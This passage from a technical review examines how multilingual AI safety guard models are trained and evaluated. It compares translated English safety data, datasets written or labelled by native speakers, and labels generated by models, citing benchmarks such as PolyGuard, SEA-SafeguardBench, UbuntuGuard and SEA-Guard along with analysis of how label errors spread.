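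Two open translation models translated the training examples into 16 languages. TowerInstruct handled the nine it supports, including Chinese and French, and NLLB handled the other seven, including Arabic, Hindi and Thai. For the test set, GPT-4o translated each example, critiqued its translation and revised it, so the test translations are probably more accurate than the training ones. GPT-4o also graded the two training translators on the test examples. It rated 85% of the Hindi prompts entirely correct, but only 28% of the French responses. It rated fewer than 5% of those French responses bad, so most of the errors were small.

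The team then copied the English labels to the translations. They also added about 430,000 examples from real chatbot conversations in many languages and had GPT-4o label these directly. With the 1.47 million translated examples, the dataset totalled 1.91 million.

The team also tested whether filtering out bad translations would help. They trained a classifier to predict GPT-4o's quality grades and removed the examples with low predicted grades. The version of PolyGuard built on Qwen then did worse on most tests, while the version built on Ministral did better. Kumar and colleagues suggest that rough translations helped the Qwen version because the tests contain rough text too.

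### What the translated data adds

PolyGuard has an F1 of 87.1 on prompts from its own test set, compared with 68.0 for Llama Guard 3. On responses, the scores are 74.1 and 65.7. But this test set comes from the same English collection as PolyGuard's training data, and its labels are also copied from the English.

The team also trained the Qwen version on each kind of data separately. The scores are F1 multiplied by 100.

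| Training data | PolyGuard's own test | Other multilingual tests |
|---|---|---|
| Translated examples only | 85.0 | 74.6 |
| Real conversations only | 64.7 | 74.6 |
| Both | 83.8 | 74.9 |

Translated examples raised the score by 20 points on a test made the same way and by almost nothing on the others. But for the smallest version of PolyGuard, adding translated examples to the real conversations raised the score on the other tests by five points. The comparison also somewhat favours the real conversations, because GPT-4o labelled those conversations as well as two of the other tests.

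*CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Nvidia, gives better evidence of what translation adds. Nvidia already had a guard trained on an English safety dataset. The researchers translated that dataset into eight languages (Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai) and trained a new guard from the same base model.

| Test prompts | English-trained guard | Guard trained on translations |
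|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's own test, English | 86.3 | 86.6 |
| Nvidia's own test, average of the other eight | 61.1 | 84.6 |
| RTP-LX, English | 97.3 | 97.0 |
| RTP-LX, average of the other eight | 62.6 | 89.6 |
| RTP-LX, Arabic | 24.5 | 85.9 |

On Nvidia's own test, the gap between English and the other languages shrank from 25 points to 2. The RTP-LX result is more convincing because people translated and labelled that test. But most of its prompts are harmful, so it is a poor measure of false alarms.

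Averaged over eight sets of test results, F1 rose from 64.2 to 81.7. Two of those sets, from MultiJail and XSafety, have inconsistent labels. On both, every guard's precision works out to 100% in every language except English, which is possible only if the team counted all the non-English prompts as harmful. Precision is lower in English, so the team must have counted some English prompts as harmless. These two tests are therefore poor evidence of how English compares with other languages.

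A developer can get most of the benefit of translation without covering every language. Joshi and colleagues trained guards on between two and 12 languages and tested each guard on 17. The average F1 on their own prompts was 79.1 after training on English and Hindi, 84.3 after adding Arabic and Japanese, and only 85.3 with 12 training languages.

### What PolyGuard's human check measured

Kumar and colleagues recruited 191 people online to check 50 examples from their data in each of the 16 languages, with three annotators for each example. The annotators rated each translation from 0 to 100, then labelled both the English original and the translation as harmful or safe.

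The translations got an average rating of 81. The team also compared each example's majority label in English with its majority label in translation, and agreement was very high, with an average Krippendorff's α of 0.94. If about half of the examples were harmful, changing one label in 50 gives an α of about 0.96, and changing six gives 0.76. By this conversion, translation changed the majority label for about 23 of the 800 examples, or 3%. Six of those were in Japanese, the most of any language, and none were in French, Spanish or Swedish.

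Agreement between annotators was only moderate. The paper gives an α of 0.46, although the figures it lists for each language average about 0.41. On either figure, two annotators of the same text disagreed more than a quarter of the time. Translation preserved people's judgments, including the doubtful ones, and was not the main cause of the disagreement, since annotators disagreed about as often on the English originals as on the translations.

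The 0.94 may also be too high, because the same three people labelled both versions of each example. Someone who has just decided that an English joke is harmless is unlikely to change their mind when they read it in Polish. A stricter check would give the English text and the translation to different people.

The paper also does not report how often the annotators' majority label matched the label in the dataset. This comparison matters more because it would help show how many of the English labels were wrong to begin with.

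### How label errors spread

Suppose a share e of the English labels is wrong, and translation changes whether an example is harmful in a share t of cases. A copied label is wrong if the English label was wrong and translation changed nothing, or if the English label was right and translation changed the harm. If the two kinds of error are independent,

share of wrong labels = e(1 − t) + (1 − e)t

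With e = 10% and t = 5%, the first part is 9.5% and the second is 4.5%, so 14% of the labels are wrong in each new language. In another 0.5% of cases the two errors cancel, for example when a harmful request wrongly labelled safe becomes harmless in translation.

The 4.5% will fall partly on different examples in different languages, since an idiom that confuses a translator into Thai may cause no trouble in Dutch. The 9.5% falls on largely the same examples in every language. If 1,000 English examples are translated into 16 languages, about 100 have a wrong English label, and each of those is mislabeled in about 15 of its 16 translations. If translation errors are independent between languages, about 44 of the 100 are mislabeled in all 16. If the 14% were instead spread at random in every language, almost certainly no example would be mislabeled in all 16.

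If a label is wrong, translating the example into more languages only copies the error. Checking whether the labels agree across languages does not reveal it, because every translation carries the same copied label.

Wrong labels do more damage when they follow a consistent pattern. A model can tolerate some random mistakes, because correct labels on similar examples outweigh them. But if the English data consistently marks one kind of scam as safe, the guard learns to treat that scam as safe in every language. If the test labels contain the same mistake, the test counts the guard's wrong answers as correct.

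For WildGuardMix, the audit described earlier gives a rough idea of e. If its human annotators were right, e was 8% for prompts and 18% for responses. If t is 3%, as in the human check, about 10.5% of the copied prompt labels and 20% of the copied response labels would be wrong. Errors in the English labels would account for 7.8 of those percentage points for prompts and 17.5 for responses.

These are only illustrations. Kumar and colleagues revised some of the labels, and people often disagree about the right label. Borderline examples are probably more likely both to be mislabeled and to change in translation. Still, the English labels look like a much larger source of error than translation, at least in these 16 languages.

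### Why back-translation misses a wrong label

Many teams filter their translations, but mostly for translation errors. *LLMs Lost in Translation* reuses English risk categories in four other languages. For each prompt, it keeps whichever of several machine translations has the highest automatic quality score, and it drops prompts with no good translation. The score rates only the translation, so a perfectly translated prompt gets a top score even if its risk category is wrong.

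Joshi and colleagues check safety more directly. They translate each example back into English and run Nvidia's English guard on both the original and the back-translation. If the two verdicts differ, they discard the example.

This filter can catch serious mistranslations. In MultiJail, for example, "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car". A back-translation would probably have kept the mistake, so the guard would have labeled the original harmful and the back-translation safe, and the filter would have removed the example.

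Suppose the English dataset contains a script for Taiwan's cash-machine scam, and both the dataset and the English guard wrongly treat it as ordinary customer service. A more accurate translation makes the wrong label more likely to survive, because the script keeps its meaning when translated back into English and the guard classifies it as safe again. The example then stays in the training data, labelled safe in all nine languages.

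The filter throws away good translations when the back-translation is bad, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. It probably also removes many borderline prompts, because a small change in wording may change the guard's verdict on them. The remaining data would then be easier to classify than real traffic.

Nvidia's pipeline also tries to adapt the data to other cultures. Before translation, one model picks out examples tied to a culture, and another rewrites them in English for the target culture, changing details such as names, places and festivals. Four models then vote on whether the new version is harmful, and the team keeps it only if the vote matches the original label. The pipeline therefore discards a harmless remark that becomes a serious insult in its Indian version, although such cases are the most useful for teaching a guard about India.

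The adaptation raised the average F1 from 81.7 to 82.8. About four-fifths of the gain was on PolyGuard's test prompts and XSafety, which consist largely of translated English prompts, so the gain may come more from the extra variety in the training data than from cultural knowledge. GPT-4o rated the rewrites 3.74 out of 5 on average. Some were unchanged or changed only superficially.

### Labels judged without the other version

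In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, a judge model, Gemma 3 12B, labelled 1,213 prompts in English and 11 other languages without seeing any other version of the prompt. This test avoids one weakness of PolyGuard's human check.

Its labels for the translation and the English original matched 92.6% of the time. Of the prompts it labeled harmful in English, it labeled 6.7% harmless after translation, with rates from 5.2% in Russian to 8.6% in Persian.

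These figures overstate the damage from translation because the judge is unreliable. It matched the datasets' original labels on only 88.7% of the untranslated English prompts, compared with an average of 86.8% of the translations. If the judge is equally good in every language, the formula above implies that translation changed whether a prompt was harmful in about 2.5% of cases. That is close to the 3% from PolyGuard's human check, though both estimates are rough.

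Agreement also depended on the kind of prompt. It was 99.2% on StrongREJECT, which contains clearly harmful requests, but about 90% on two sets of borderline prompts. Translation is therefore most likely to change the labels on borderline prompts, which are also the hardest to label correctly in English.

When the same judge was given the English text and the translation together, it rated 99.6% of the translations as preserving the intent or, for mathematics problems, the content. This figure is not directly comparable with the 92.6%, because the question was easier and the set of texts was wider. But the large difference is another reason to be wary of checks that show both versions at once. A check by bilingual people, covering 15 examples per language, is planned but not finished.

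The authors found 274 "translations" (1.2% of the total) that were still in English but had passed the automatic format checks. Most were short questions from XSTest.

### More natural text, less reliable labels

Translated prompts often do not sound like something a native speaker would write. To address this, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025), in *MrGuard*, had GPT-4o-mini translate English prompts into Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish, then write a version with local references and harder versions full of slang and expressions that are difficult to put into English. They told the model to keep the safety label the same. For the plain translations used in the first stage of training, GPT-4o-mini also judged each prompt again, and the team discarded those whose new label conflicted with the English one.

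One native speaker each for Arabic, Chinese and Russian rated 100 sentences. A score of 0 meant the safety label had changed, 1 meant the label still held but the meaning had changed, and 2 meant neither had changed.

| Version | Arabic | Chinese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain translation | 1.98 | 1.75 | 1.90 |
| Local references | 1.67 | 1.73 | 1.91 |
| Hard to translate | 1.32 | 1.58 | 1.75 |

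In all three languages, the hardest versions scored lowest. In Arabic, a plain translation almost always kept both the label and the meaning, but the hardest version often did not. Copying the English label becomes riskier as a prompt gets closer to what an Arabic speaker would write.

The number of changed labels cannot be calculated from the averages. An average of 1.32 could mean that 68 of the 100 sentences changed in meaning and none changed label, or that 34 changed label and the rest were translated perfectly. The raters also accepted the English label and judged only whether it still fitted, so they could not correct a label that was wrong from the start.

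MrGuard did well with very little translated data. Yang and colleagues translated only 2,000 of their 30,000 English examples for the first stage of training and used another 2,000 for the second. On RTP-LX, MrGuard's F1 was 91.0 in its five training languages and 86.9 in French, Hindi and Swahili, which it had not trained on. A guard trained on the same English data without translations scored 53.5 and 37.2. MrGuard also learned to explain its verdicts, which accounts for part of the improvement. Its higher scores on three other tests are less informative because the team treated every prompt in them as harmful.

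### From 13 training languages to 100

Kumar and colleagues say they could not extend their method to low-resource languages because no existing models are good enough in those languages. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) tried to avoid this problem by training a guard on languages with good translation and relying on it to apply what it learned to related languages.

Their guard uses XLM-R, a small language model already trained on text in 100 languages. They translated the MultiJail prompts into all 100 and averaged XLM-R's internal representations of the prompts in each language. They sorted the languages into eight groups by how similar these averages were. They picked one or two languages with plenty of data from each group, 13 in total, and translated an English safety dataset into them.

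They report detailed results for 11 low-resource languages, including Hausa, Pashto and Sinhala, in which the guard had no safety training. Over six tests, the larger version averaged an F1 of 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in the 11 languages. These scores are encouraging, but some of the tests contain only harmful prompts, so they cannot measure false alarms. The test from the same dataset as the training data has both safe and unsafe examples, and on it the score fell from 85.2 in English to 78.3 in Hausa.

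Training on a related language worked about as well as training on the target language. A guard trained in Hindi scored 83.9 in Assamese and 86.1 in Sindhi, compared with 84.7 and 85.6 for guards trained in those languages. But all of these tests are machine translations, so they do not measure how well the guard handles messages that Assamese or Hausa speakers write.

The figure of 100 languages describes what XLM-R can process more than what anyone has tested in detail. Such totals generally deserve suspicion. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026), an audit of 21 resources for Hausa, Swahili and French, found that claims of broad coverage routinely prove wrong when checked for a single language.

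### The gap that translation closes

Translating English safety data closes much of the gap in recognizing familiar harms in another language, as long as the English data describes those harms correctly and the translation is good. The translated data still lacks harms that the English data omits, such as the local Southeast Asian harms in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, and it repeats the English data's mistakes about the harms it does cover.

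Bansal and Mishra found a sign of this difference when they tested their guard on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of examples about local norms that did not come from translation. The larger version of the guard scored 56.8, well below its results on translated tests. The smaller version scored 69.4, although it did worse than the larger one on most of the translated tests. A guard that supports only English scored 67.4, which suggests that the test is mostly in English and that its content caused the difficulty.

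One advantage of label projection is that it copies corrections as well as errors. Correcting one English label in PolyGuard's data would correct it in all 17 languages. In the example with 14% wrong labels, halving the translation errors would lower the figure to 12%, while halving the English label errors would lower it to 9.5%. Reviewing doubtful English examples before translating them may therefore improve the Thai or Arabic data more than buying a better translator would, but it would not add harms missing from the English data.

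## Safety data written or labelled by native speakers

Local people can provide examples of harms that the English data lacks, and several teams have built safety data with native speakers. How much these speakers contribute varies widely. They may write the text, correct a translation, or decide what counts as harmful in their country, but few projects involve all three.

RabakBench, the Singaporean benchmark mentioned earlier, started from Singlish comments on local web forums (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *Lost in Localization*). Three language models labelled the examples, and GPT-4o mini translated them into Chinese, Malay and Tamil with the labels unchanged. Only the Singlish text is therefore native.

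| Study | Where the text came from | Where the labels came from |
|---|---|---|
| *SEA-SafeguardBench*, general | English test sets, machine-translated, then edited by speakers | The English test sets |
| *SEA-SafeguardBench*, in-the-wild | Speakers writing about local subjects | The writers |
| *SEA-SafeguardBench*, content generation | Local taboos, put into English templates by a model, then translated by people | Four annotators per item |
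| Krasnodębska and colleagues (Polish) | Language models writing in Polish | Llama Guard, corrected by annotators |
| *UbuntuGuard* (African languages) | Local experts' questions, expanded by models and machine-translated | Models told to follow or break a rule |
| Chua and colleagues (Singapore) | Forum comments and variants, machine-translated from Singlish | Three models, checked against six people |

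A prompt in fluent Thai can still reflect an American idea of what is dangerous, and an English prompt can be labelled according to Thai norms. Testing a guard on both kinds of prompt makes it possible to separate its trouble with a language from its trouble with local harms.

### Three tests from Southeast Asia

*SEA-SafeguardBench* covers English and seven Southeast Asian languages: Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. Its 13,830 prompts and 7,810 responses form three subsets.

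The general subset takes 200 items from each of three English test sets, including WildGuardMix. Speakers edited every machine translation to sound natural and could make the wording ruder where appropriate. Each language has the same 349 harmful prompts and 251 safe ones.

For the in-the-wild subset, speakers chose local subjects such as festivals, landmarks and public figures. They wrote one safe prompt and one harmful prompt about each subject, in their own language and in English.

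The content-generation subset began with lists of things people should not do in each country. A model turned these into requests for articles encouraging the behaviour, instructions for it, or misleading claims that it was acceptable. GPT-4o wrote the responses, and translators put the requests and responses into the local language. Annotators applied the usual safety rules, plus a rule that the text must suit the country's traditions and regulations. This subset's labels are the most local, although a model wrote most of its text.

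The team tested specialised guards and general-purpose models. On average, AUPRC for prompts (on a scale of 0 to 100) was 5.7 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English on the general subset, 6.1 lower on the in-the-wild subset and 5.4 lower on content generation. For responses, it was 5.7 and 5.8 points lower in the two available comparisons. Models did worst in Tamil and Burmese.

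These averages hide some complete failures. OpenAI's moderation service scored 88.0 on the general prompts in English. In Burmese, it flagged none of the 349 harmful prompts, and its AUPRC was 58.3, which is what random scores would get because 58% of the prompts are harmful.

### Local harms missed in English

Content appears to affect performance far more than language does. In English, the average AUPRC for prompts was 36.4 points lower on the content-generation subset than on the general subset. Llama Guard 4's score fell from 92.6 to 46.0. Translation cannot close this gap because the prompts are already in English.

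However, the figures exaggerate the gap. Only 22% of the content-generation prompts are harmful, so a classifier that scored prompts at random would also lose about 36 points between the two subsets. Just over half of the prompts are labelled "sensitive", meaning that they might upset some people or that annotators disagreed about them, and the main results count these prompts as safe. Without them, Llama Guard 4 scores 75.5 and Llama Guard 3 scores 89.9, which is close to Llama Guard 3's 93.9 on the general prompts.

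The published F1 scores, false-alarm rates and label counts allow a better comparison. The table shows how many harmful and safe prompts the two guards flagged in English, but leaves out the sensitive prompts.

| English prompts | Llama Guard 3: harmful flagged | Llama Guard 3: safe flagged | Llama Guard 4: harmful flagged | Llama Guard 4: safe flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 79% | 12% | 70% | 9% |
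| In-the-wild | 60% | 0.1% | 53% | 0.3% |
| Content generation | 50% | 2% | 37% | 5% |

Both guards miss far more locally harmful prompts than general ones, even in English. Llama Guard 3 also catches only about half of the harmful content-generation prompts after translation into the local languages. The language matters much less than the content for this guard and these prompts.

The thresholds explain many of the misses. On the in-the-wild prompts in English, Llama Guard 3 has an AUPRC of 97.3, so harmful prompts nearly always score above safe ones, but many still score too low to be flagged. *SEA-SafeguardBench* found that the F1 of Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma peaked at a threshold of about 0.1, below the usual 0.5.

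A lower threshold would work less well for content generation because it would also flag more of the sensitive prompts. When sensitive prompts count as safe, Llama Guard 3's AUPRC in English drops from 89.9 to 56.7. The guard can usually distinguish harmful prompts from clearly safe ones, but it has trouble distinguishing harmful prompts from those that some local people merely find offensive.

Some of the guards' apparent misses are disagreements about what a guard should block. Llama Guard's 14 categories do not include local taboos, which are the first harm listed in the Southeast Asian writers' instructions. Llama Guard 3 passed a request for a post insisting that a sky lantern festival does not disturb flights, and another to mock a museum as creepy and not worth visiting. Thai annotators labelled both requests harmful, though many people would call the second rude at most.

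The models that answer users also seem to do worse on local subjects. Llama 3.1 70B gave safe answers to 90.9% of general English prompts, 83.2% of in-the-wild English prompts and 70.9% of in-the-wild prompts in Southeast Asian languages. But a different model judged the answers in each group, so differences between the judges may explain part of the drop.

### Writing the local rules down

Developers can give some guards a written policy with each request, so the guards do not have to rely on what they learned in training. *UbuntuGuard* tests this with topics from six African countries. It starts from questions written by 155 local experts, including health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. For each question used, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how a chatbot should respond in that country. Two other models then wrote conversations in which the chatbot followed the rules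 or broke at least one.

One question concerns a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the dangers of smoking. A guard model does not need training examples of this belief if it is given a rule to check for chatbot answers that endorse it.

The table gives F1 scores multiplied by 100. In the second column, the rules are in English and the conversations are in an African language. In the third, both are in the African language.

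| Model | All in English | English rules, African-language conversation | All in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |

The first three models apply the local rules almost perfectly in English but lose 17 to 22 points when everything is in an African language. Written rules therefore seem to help with unfamiliar local harms, but the language gap remains. Llama Guard 3 relies on its built-in categories, which probably explains much of its low score in English.

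The near-perfect English scores partly result from the test's design. The violations may be easier to spot than a real conversation that offends local norms, because models wrote them to match written rules. No local annotator judged each example as safe or harmful. The experts wrote the original questions, but GPT-5 set the rules.

Translation errors could also explain part of the fall in African languages. Google Translate produced all the translated rules and conversations, and an automatic quality check removed many of them. The Igbo test set shrank from 388 items to 98, and the team dropped Tumbuka. Native speakers checked translations in only four languages, with one person reviewing 20 items in each. The team used these reviews to set one quality threshold for all ten remaining languages.

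### Comparing local and translated training data

*LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a controlled test of local training data. It describes a guard for Singapore, a small classifier trained on the output of a fixed OpenAI embedding model. With the same design, the average F1 was 80.3 after training on Singaporean comments alone, 45.3 on public English data alone, and 81.5 on both.

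A 35-point difference is strong evidence that local data helps on these tests, but the tests are mostly Singaporean. The amount of data may also account for part of the difference, because the final training set has over five times as many local comments as public English texts. The same team created RabakBench and labelled it and the training data with the same harm categories and the same three models. LionGuard 2 would therefore have an advantage on RabakBench even if the benchmark's labels reflected the models' labelling tendencies more than Singaporeans' opinions.

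*SEA-SafeguardBench*, from a different team, also evaluates LionGuard 2. On its English in-the-wild prompts about Singapore, LionGuard 2 had an F1 of 88.6, compared with 76.1 for Llama Guard 3. Their AUPRC scores were almost equal (96.7 and 95.9), so most of the lead in F1 came from where the classification thresholds were set. On the content-generation prompts about Singapore, LionGuard 2 had the lower AUPRC, 32.1 compared with 44.4. Its training on forum comments evidently did not prepare it for the taboos in that test.

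Tan and colleagues also tried adding machine translations of the Singlish data. The table shows F1 multiplied by 100 on three Tamil tests.

| Training data | RabakBench | SGHateCheck | Third Tamil test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singlish only | 50.9 | 45.6 | 30.0 |
| Singlish plus Malay and Tamil translations | 23.1 | 36.5 | 23.1 |
| Tamil translations only | 21.2 | 21.3 | 9.2 |
| Final mix of Singlish and English | 66.5 | 64.5 | 71.5 |

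The translations made the guard worse at Tamil on all three tests. After a manual review, the team suspects that GPT-4o mini's translations lost the toxicity or got the context wrong. Joshi and colleagues found large gains from translating Nvidia's English safety data, but forum slang is much harder to translate than ordinary English. Neither study trained a guard on text written by Tamil speakers, so they can't show how much better such data would be.

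For PL-Guard, Krasnodębska and colleagues created 6,487 Polish training examples and 900 test examples. Annotators reviewed Llama Guard's labels using Llama Guard's categories, so the data has Polish judgments but no separate categories for Polish harms. The team trained several guards on this data, then added translated data in two steps. The table shows the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe text.

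| Guard and training data | PL-Guard test | Same test with spelling errors | Translated WildGuardMix test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HerBERT, PL-Guard only | 0.927 | 0.913 | 0.678 |
| HerBERT, plus translated WildGuardMix | 0.931 | 0.901 | 0.785 |
| HerBERT, plus PolyGuard's Polish data | 0.935 | 0.879 | 0.828 |
| Llama Guard 3, no extra training | 0.840 | 0.753 | 0.784 |
| Llama Guard 3, PL-Guard only | 0.889 | 0.782 | 0.794 |
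| Llama Guard 3, all three datasets | 0.938 | 0.814 | 0.836 |

Training on about 143,500 additional translated examples barely improved the PL-Guard test score of HerBERT, a small model built for Polish, and made it worse at handling spelling errors. The same examples raised its score on the translated test by 15 points. Each kind of data helped most on a test made in the same way. Llama Guard 3 gained from the translated data on all three tests, although the added data made its training set 23 times as large.

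The team trained none of its own guards on translated data alone. The nearest comparison is PolyGuard's Qwen version, which was trained largely on translations and scored 0.924 on the PL-Guard test, almost the same as HerBERT trained only on PL-Guard data. The two guards have different base models and very different amounts of training data, but native data seems to have only a small advantage for familiar harms in a language with good machine translation.

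### How much the base model has to know

Hsu and colleagues argue that safety training cannot give a guard model cultural knowledge that its base model lacks. They built Breeze Guard from Breeze 2, a model with extra training on Traditional Chinese text, and trained it on human-verified synthetic examples of harms specific to Taiwan.

Their test, TS-Bench, has 200 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones on similar subjects. In one pair, the harmful prompt spreads a myth that eating shrimp with lemon juice produces arsenic and the harmless one debunks it, so a guard cannot classify both correctly by reacting only to the word "arsenic". Besides its large lead on scams, Breeze Guard beat Granite Guardian by 0.43 in F1 on unlawful financial advice. It did slightly worse than Granite Guardian on two English tests.

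The comparison cannot show whether Breeze Guard's advantage came from the base model or the safety examples, because Granite Guardian had neither. Breeze 2 is Llama 3 with further training, so the team could test the claim by training plain Llama 3 on the same safety examples.

An experiment in *SEA-SafeguardBench* gives the idea some support. The team told three models to consider the relevant country's norms when classifying content-generation prompts. The AUPRC of Gemma-SEA-LION, which has extra training on Southeast Asian text, rose by 3.5 points in English and 7.3 in the local languages. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o did slightly worse with the instruction.

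But without the instruction, Gemma-SEA-LION scored no better than the ordinary Gemma model of the same size. The team did not give ordinary Gemma the instruction, so the improvement may come from something all Gemma models share. Even so, asking a model to respect local norms does not always help.

### When local people disagree

The Southeast Asian annotators disagreed more about cultural subjects than about general ones. Some Thai annotators considered criticism of the royal family safe and others considered it unsafe, a disagreement that a single Thai label would hide. *SEA-SafeguardBench* explains that insulting the family has legal consequences in Thailand, while criticism is legal but still inappropriate to some people.

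The "sensitive" label preserves some of the disagreement among annotators, but its meaning is unclear. The main description gives annotators two choices, safe and unsafe, while their instructions also let them choose "sensitive". The team also used the label whenever no choice had a majority. It may therefore mean that annotators agreed a text was delicate or that they could not agree.

The team compared the scores of three guard models and found that they rarely reflected this uncertainty. The models usually rated sensitive items as clearly safe or clearly harmful. A middle category such as Qwen3Guard's "controversial" could let operators send uncertain cases to a person, but only if the guard puts the right cases in it.

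Differences between countries may partly reflect who labelled the data. Annotators called 85 of the 215 content-generation prompts about the Philippines harmful, but only 8 of the 215 about Myanmar. The lists of taboos differed, and the norms may differ too, but the study had only three Filipino annotators and six Burmese ones. All 50 annotators were students at a top university in the region who had passed an English test. Older people, rural communities and religious minorities might judge the prompts differently.

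The Burmese results are also very imprecise because they are based on only eight harmful prompts. The study still gives Myanmar the same weight as every other country in its content-generation averages.

High agreement between annotators does not prove that their labels represent a country either. For PL-Guard, three annotators checked the first 100 items and reached a Krippendorff's α of 0.92. They had done this kind of work professionally and could see Llama Guard's suggested labels, and both would make agreement more likely. Only one annotator checked each of the remaining items.

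### Cost and distress

Even a small amount of good data from native speakers takes a lot of work to produce. For RabakBench, language professionals went through three rounds of translation and review to produce 20 reference translations per language. *SEA-SafeguardBench* left out Brunei, Cambodia, East Timor and Laos because the team could not find qualified annotators. Recruiting people to create data may be hardest for the languages that have the least of it.

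The work can also be distressing, because annotators read or write about abuse, suicide and violence. The Southeast Asian team warned its annotators about the content and let them opt out. This is a reasonable protection, but if the people most affected by a kind of abuse are the most likely to opt out, the labels will lack their judgment.

The team paid $18 an hour. At that rate, if each judgment takes two minutes, four judgments on each of the 1,505 prompt-response pairs in the content-generation subset would cost about $3,600. Labelling a training set the size of WildGuardMix the same way would cost about $208,000 per language, not counting the cost of writing or translating the text.

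## Labels and training examples made by models

Human labelling is unaffordable at the scale of current training sets. SEA-Guard, a family of guard models for Southeast Asia, was trained on about 870,000 examples per language. At the pay and pace assumed in the previous section, having one person label each example would cost $522,000 per language. Because of this cost and a shortage of annotators in languages such as Burmese, many developers use large language models to write the examples, label them, or both.

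A guard trained on such data learns to reproduce a teacher model's verdicts. If the teacher does not recognise a remark as an insult in Myanmar, it labels the remark safe, and the guard learns to let similar remarks through. If a developer then distils the guard into a smaller model, that model inherits the gap.

### How SEA-Guard's developers made their data

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) generated new examples for *SEA-Guard* instead of translating an existing dataset, because they wanted to cover local subjects that English datasets leave out. Their software picks a combination of country, kind of request, topic and target label, favouring combinations that have few examples so far. There are 53 topics, from food and festivals to scams and elections, and the labels are safe, sensitive and harmful. One model expands each combination into detailed guidelines. Gemma-SEA-LION, a 27-billion-parameter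 model adapted to Southeast Asia, then writes prompts in English and the local language as six different people, including a child, a retiree and a foreign visitor, so each combination yields 12 prompts. Four models write the responses.

The specification names a country because neighbouring countries often share a custom but practise it differently. During the Songkran festival, for example, a Buddhist bathing ritual comes at the beginning in Myanmar and at the end in Thailand. Advice that suits one country may be inappropriate in the other.

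To label an item, a model judges it ten times, reasoning afresh each time. On each pass it chooses one of five grades, which have severity scores of 0 (safe), 0.25 (safe to sensitive), 0.5 (sensitive), 0.75 (sensitive to harmful) and 1 (harmful). The harmfulness score is the average over the ten passes:

h(x) = Σ s_c × P(c)

Here P(c) is the share of passes that chose grade c, and s_c is that grade's severity. The item is safe if h(x) is below 0.33, harmful if it is above 0.66, and sensitive otherwise.

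Suppose a joke about a religious minority is graded sensitive in three passes, between sensitive and harmful in four, and harmful in three. Then h(x) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.75, and the label is harmful. If two of the three harmful grades had been sensitive instead, the score would be 0.65 and the label would be sensitive.

The team discarded prompts whose label did not match the specification. This removes many mistakes, but it also removes harmful prompts that the labelling model failed to recognise as harmful, which are the cases a guard most needs to learn. The team also checked that each prompt fitted its country and its topic or kind of request. They ran these checks only on the English version and copied the results to the local one, so the checks could not catch a detail that went wrong in Burmese. Finally, the team removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier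 could label with confidence, because a guard trained on them might learn to react to single words.

Thirty-two native speakers then reviewed 100 examples each. They rated 79.5% as good, 12.3% as correctly labelled but borderline in writing, and 8.2% as poor in both writing and labelling. Most of the poor examples were in Burmese, where the text sometimes switched to Thai or English.

The Burmese data may be much worse than the overall figure indicates. Four of the 32 reviewers checked Burmese, and they did 400 of the 3,200 reviews. If the percentages are based on all 3,200, about 264 reviews found a poor example. If more than half of those were in Burmese, then at least a third of the Burmese reviews found one.

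### Random mistakes and consistent ones

Ten passes help when a model's mistakes are random. If each pass has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least six of the ten are wrong is about 0.6%.

Now suppose the model's training text didn't include the fact that a certain gesture is an insult in Thailand, so 90% of passes wrongly label it harmless. At least six of the ten passes will then be wrong 99.8% of the time, so repetition makes a wrong label almost certain. Because the passes mostly agree, the score will be close to 0 and nothing will mark the item as doubtful.

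Tasawong and colleagues measured how much repeated passes improved the labelling method on SEA-SafeguardBench, the regional benchmark from the previous section. The method's average AUPRC on the in-the-wild and content-generation prompts was 79.8 with one pass, 82.7 with ten and 83.2 with 40. More passes therefore cannot remove most of the remaining error. On the content-generation prompts alone, the method scored only 68.2 in English with ten passes, so many of its labels for these prompts are probably wrong.

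A student model can do better than its teacher on some tasks. The largest SEA-Guard model averaged 80.0 on the same two sets of prompts, below the labelling method's 82.7, but 74.3 on responses, above the method's 72.7. Training on many examples can average out a teacher's random mistakes, and a better base model can also reduce them. But training on those examples can't supply a fact about Thailand that neither the teacher nor the base model has learned.

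### SEA-Guard against guards trained on translations

The table shows AUPRC on SEA-SafeguardBench. "Local subjects" refers to the in-the-wild prompts, and "local taboos" refers to the content-generation prompts. The response scores are averages across English and the local languages.

| Guard model | Local subjects, English | Local subjects, local languages | Local taboos, English | Local taboos, local languages | Responses |
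|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (Qwen) | 98.6 | 94.9 | 53.8 | 41.0 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 98.7 | 98.0 | 54.2 | 47.6 | 72.8 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 98.0 | 96.0 | 58.7 | 59.4 | 60.5 |
| SEA-Guard-4B | 99.3 | 98.8 | 58.3 | 61.2 | 71.6 |
| SEA-Guard-8B | 99.2 | 98.6 | 61.2 | 59.0 | 72.9 |
| SEA-Guard-12B | 99.5 | 99.0 | 59.7 | 61.7 | 74.3 |

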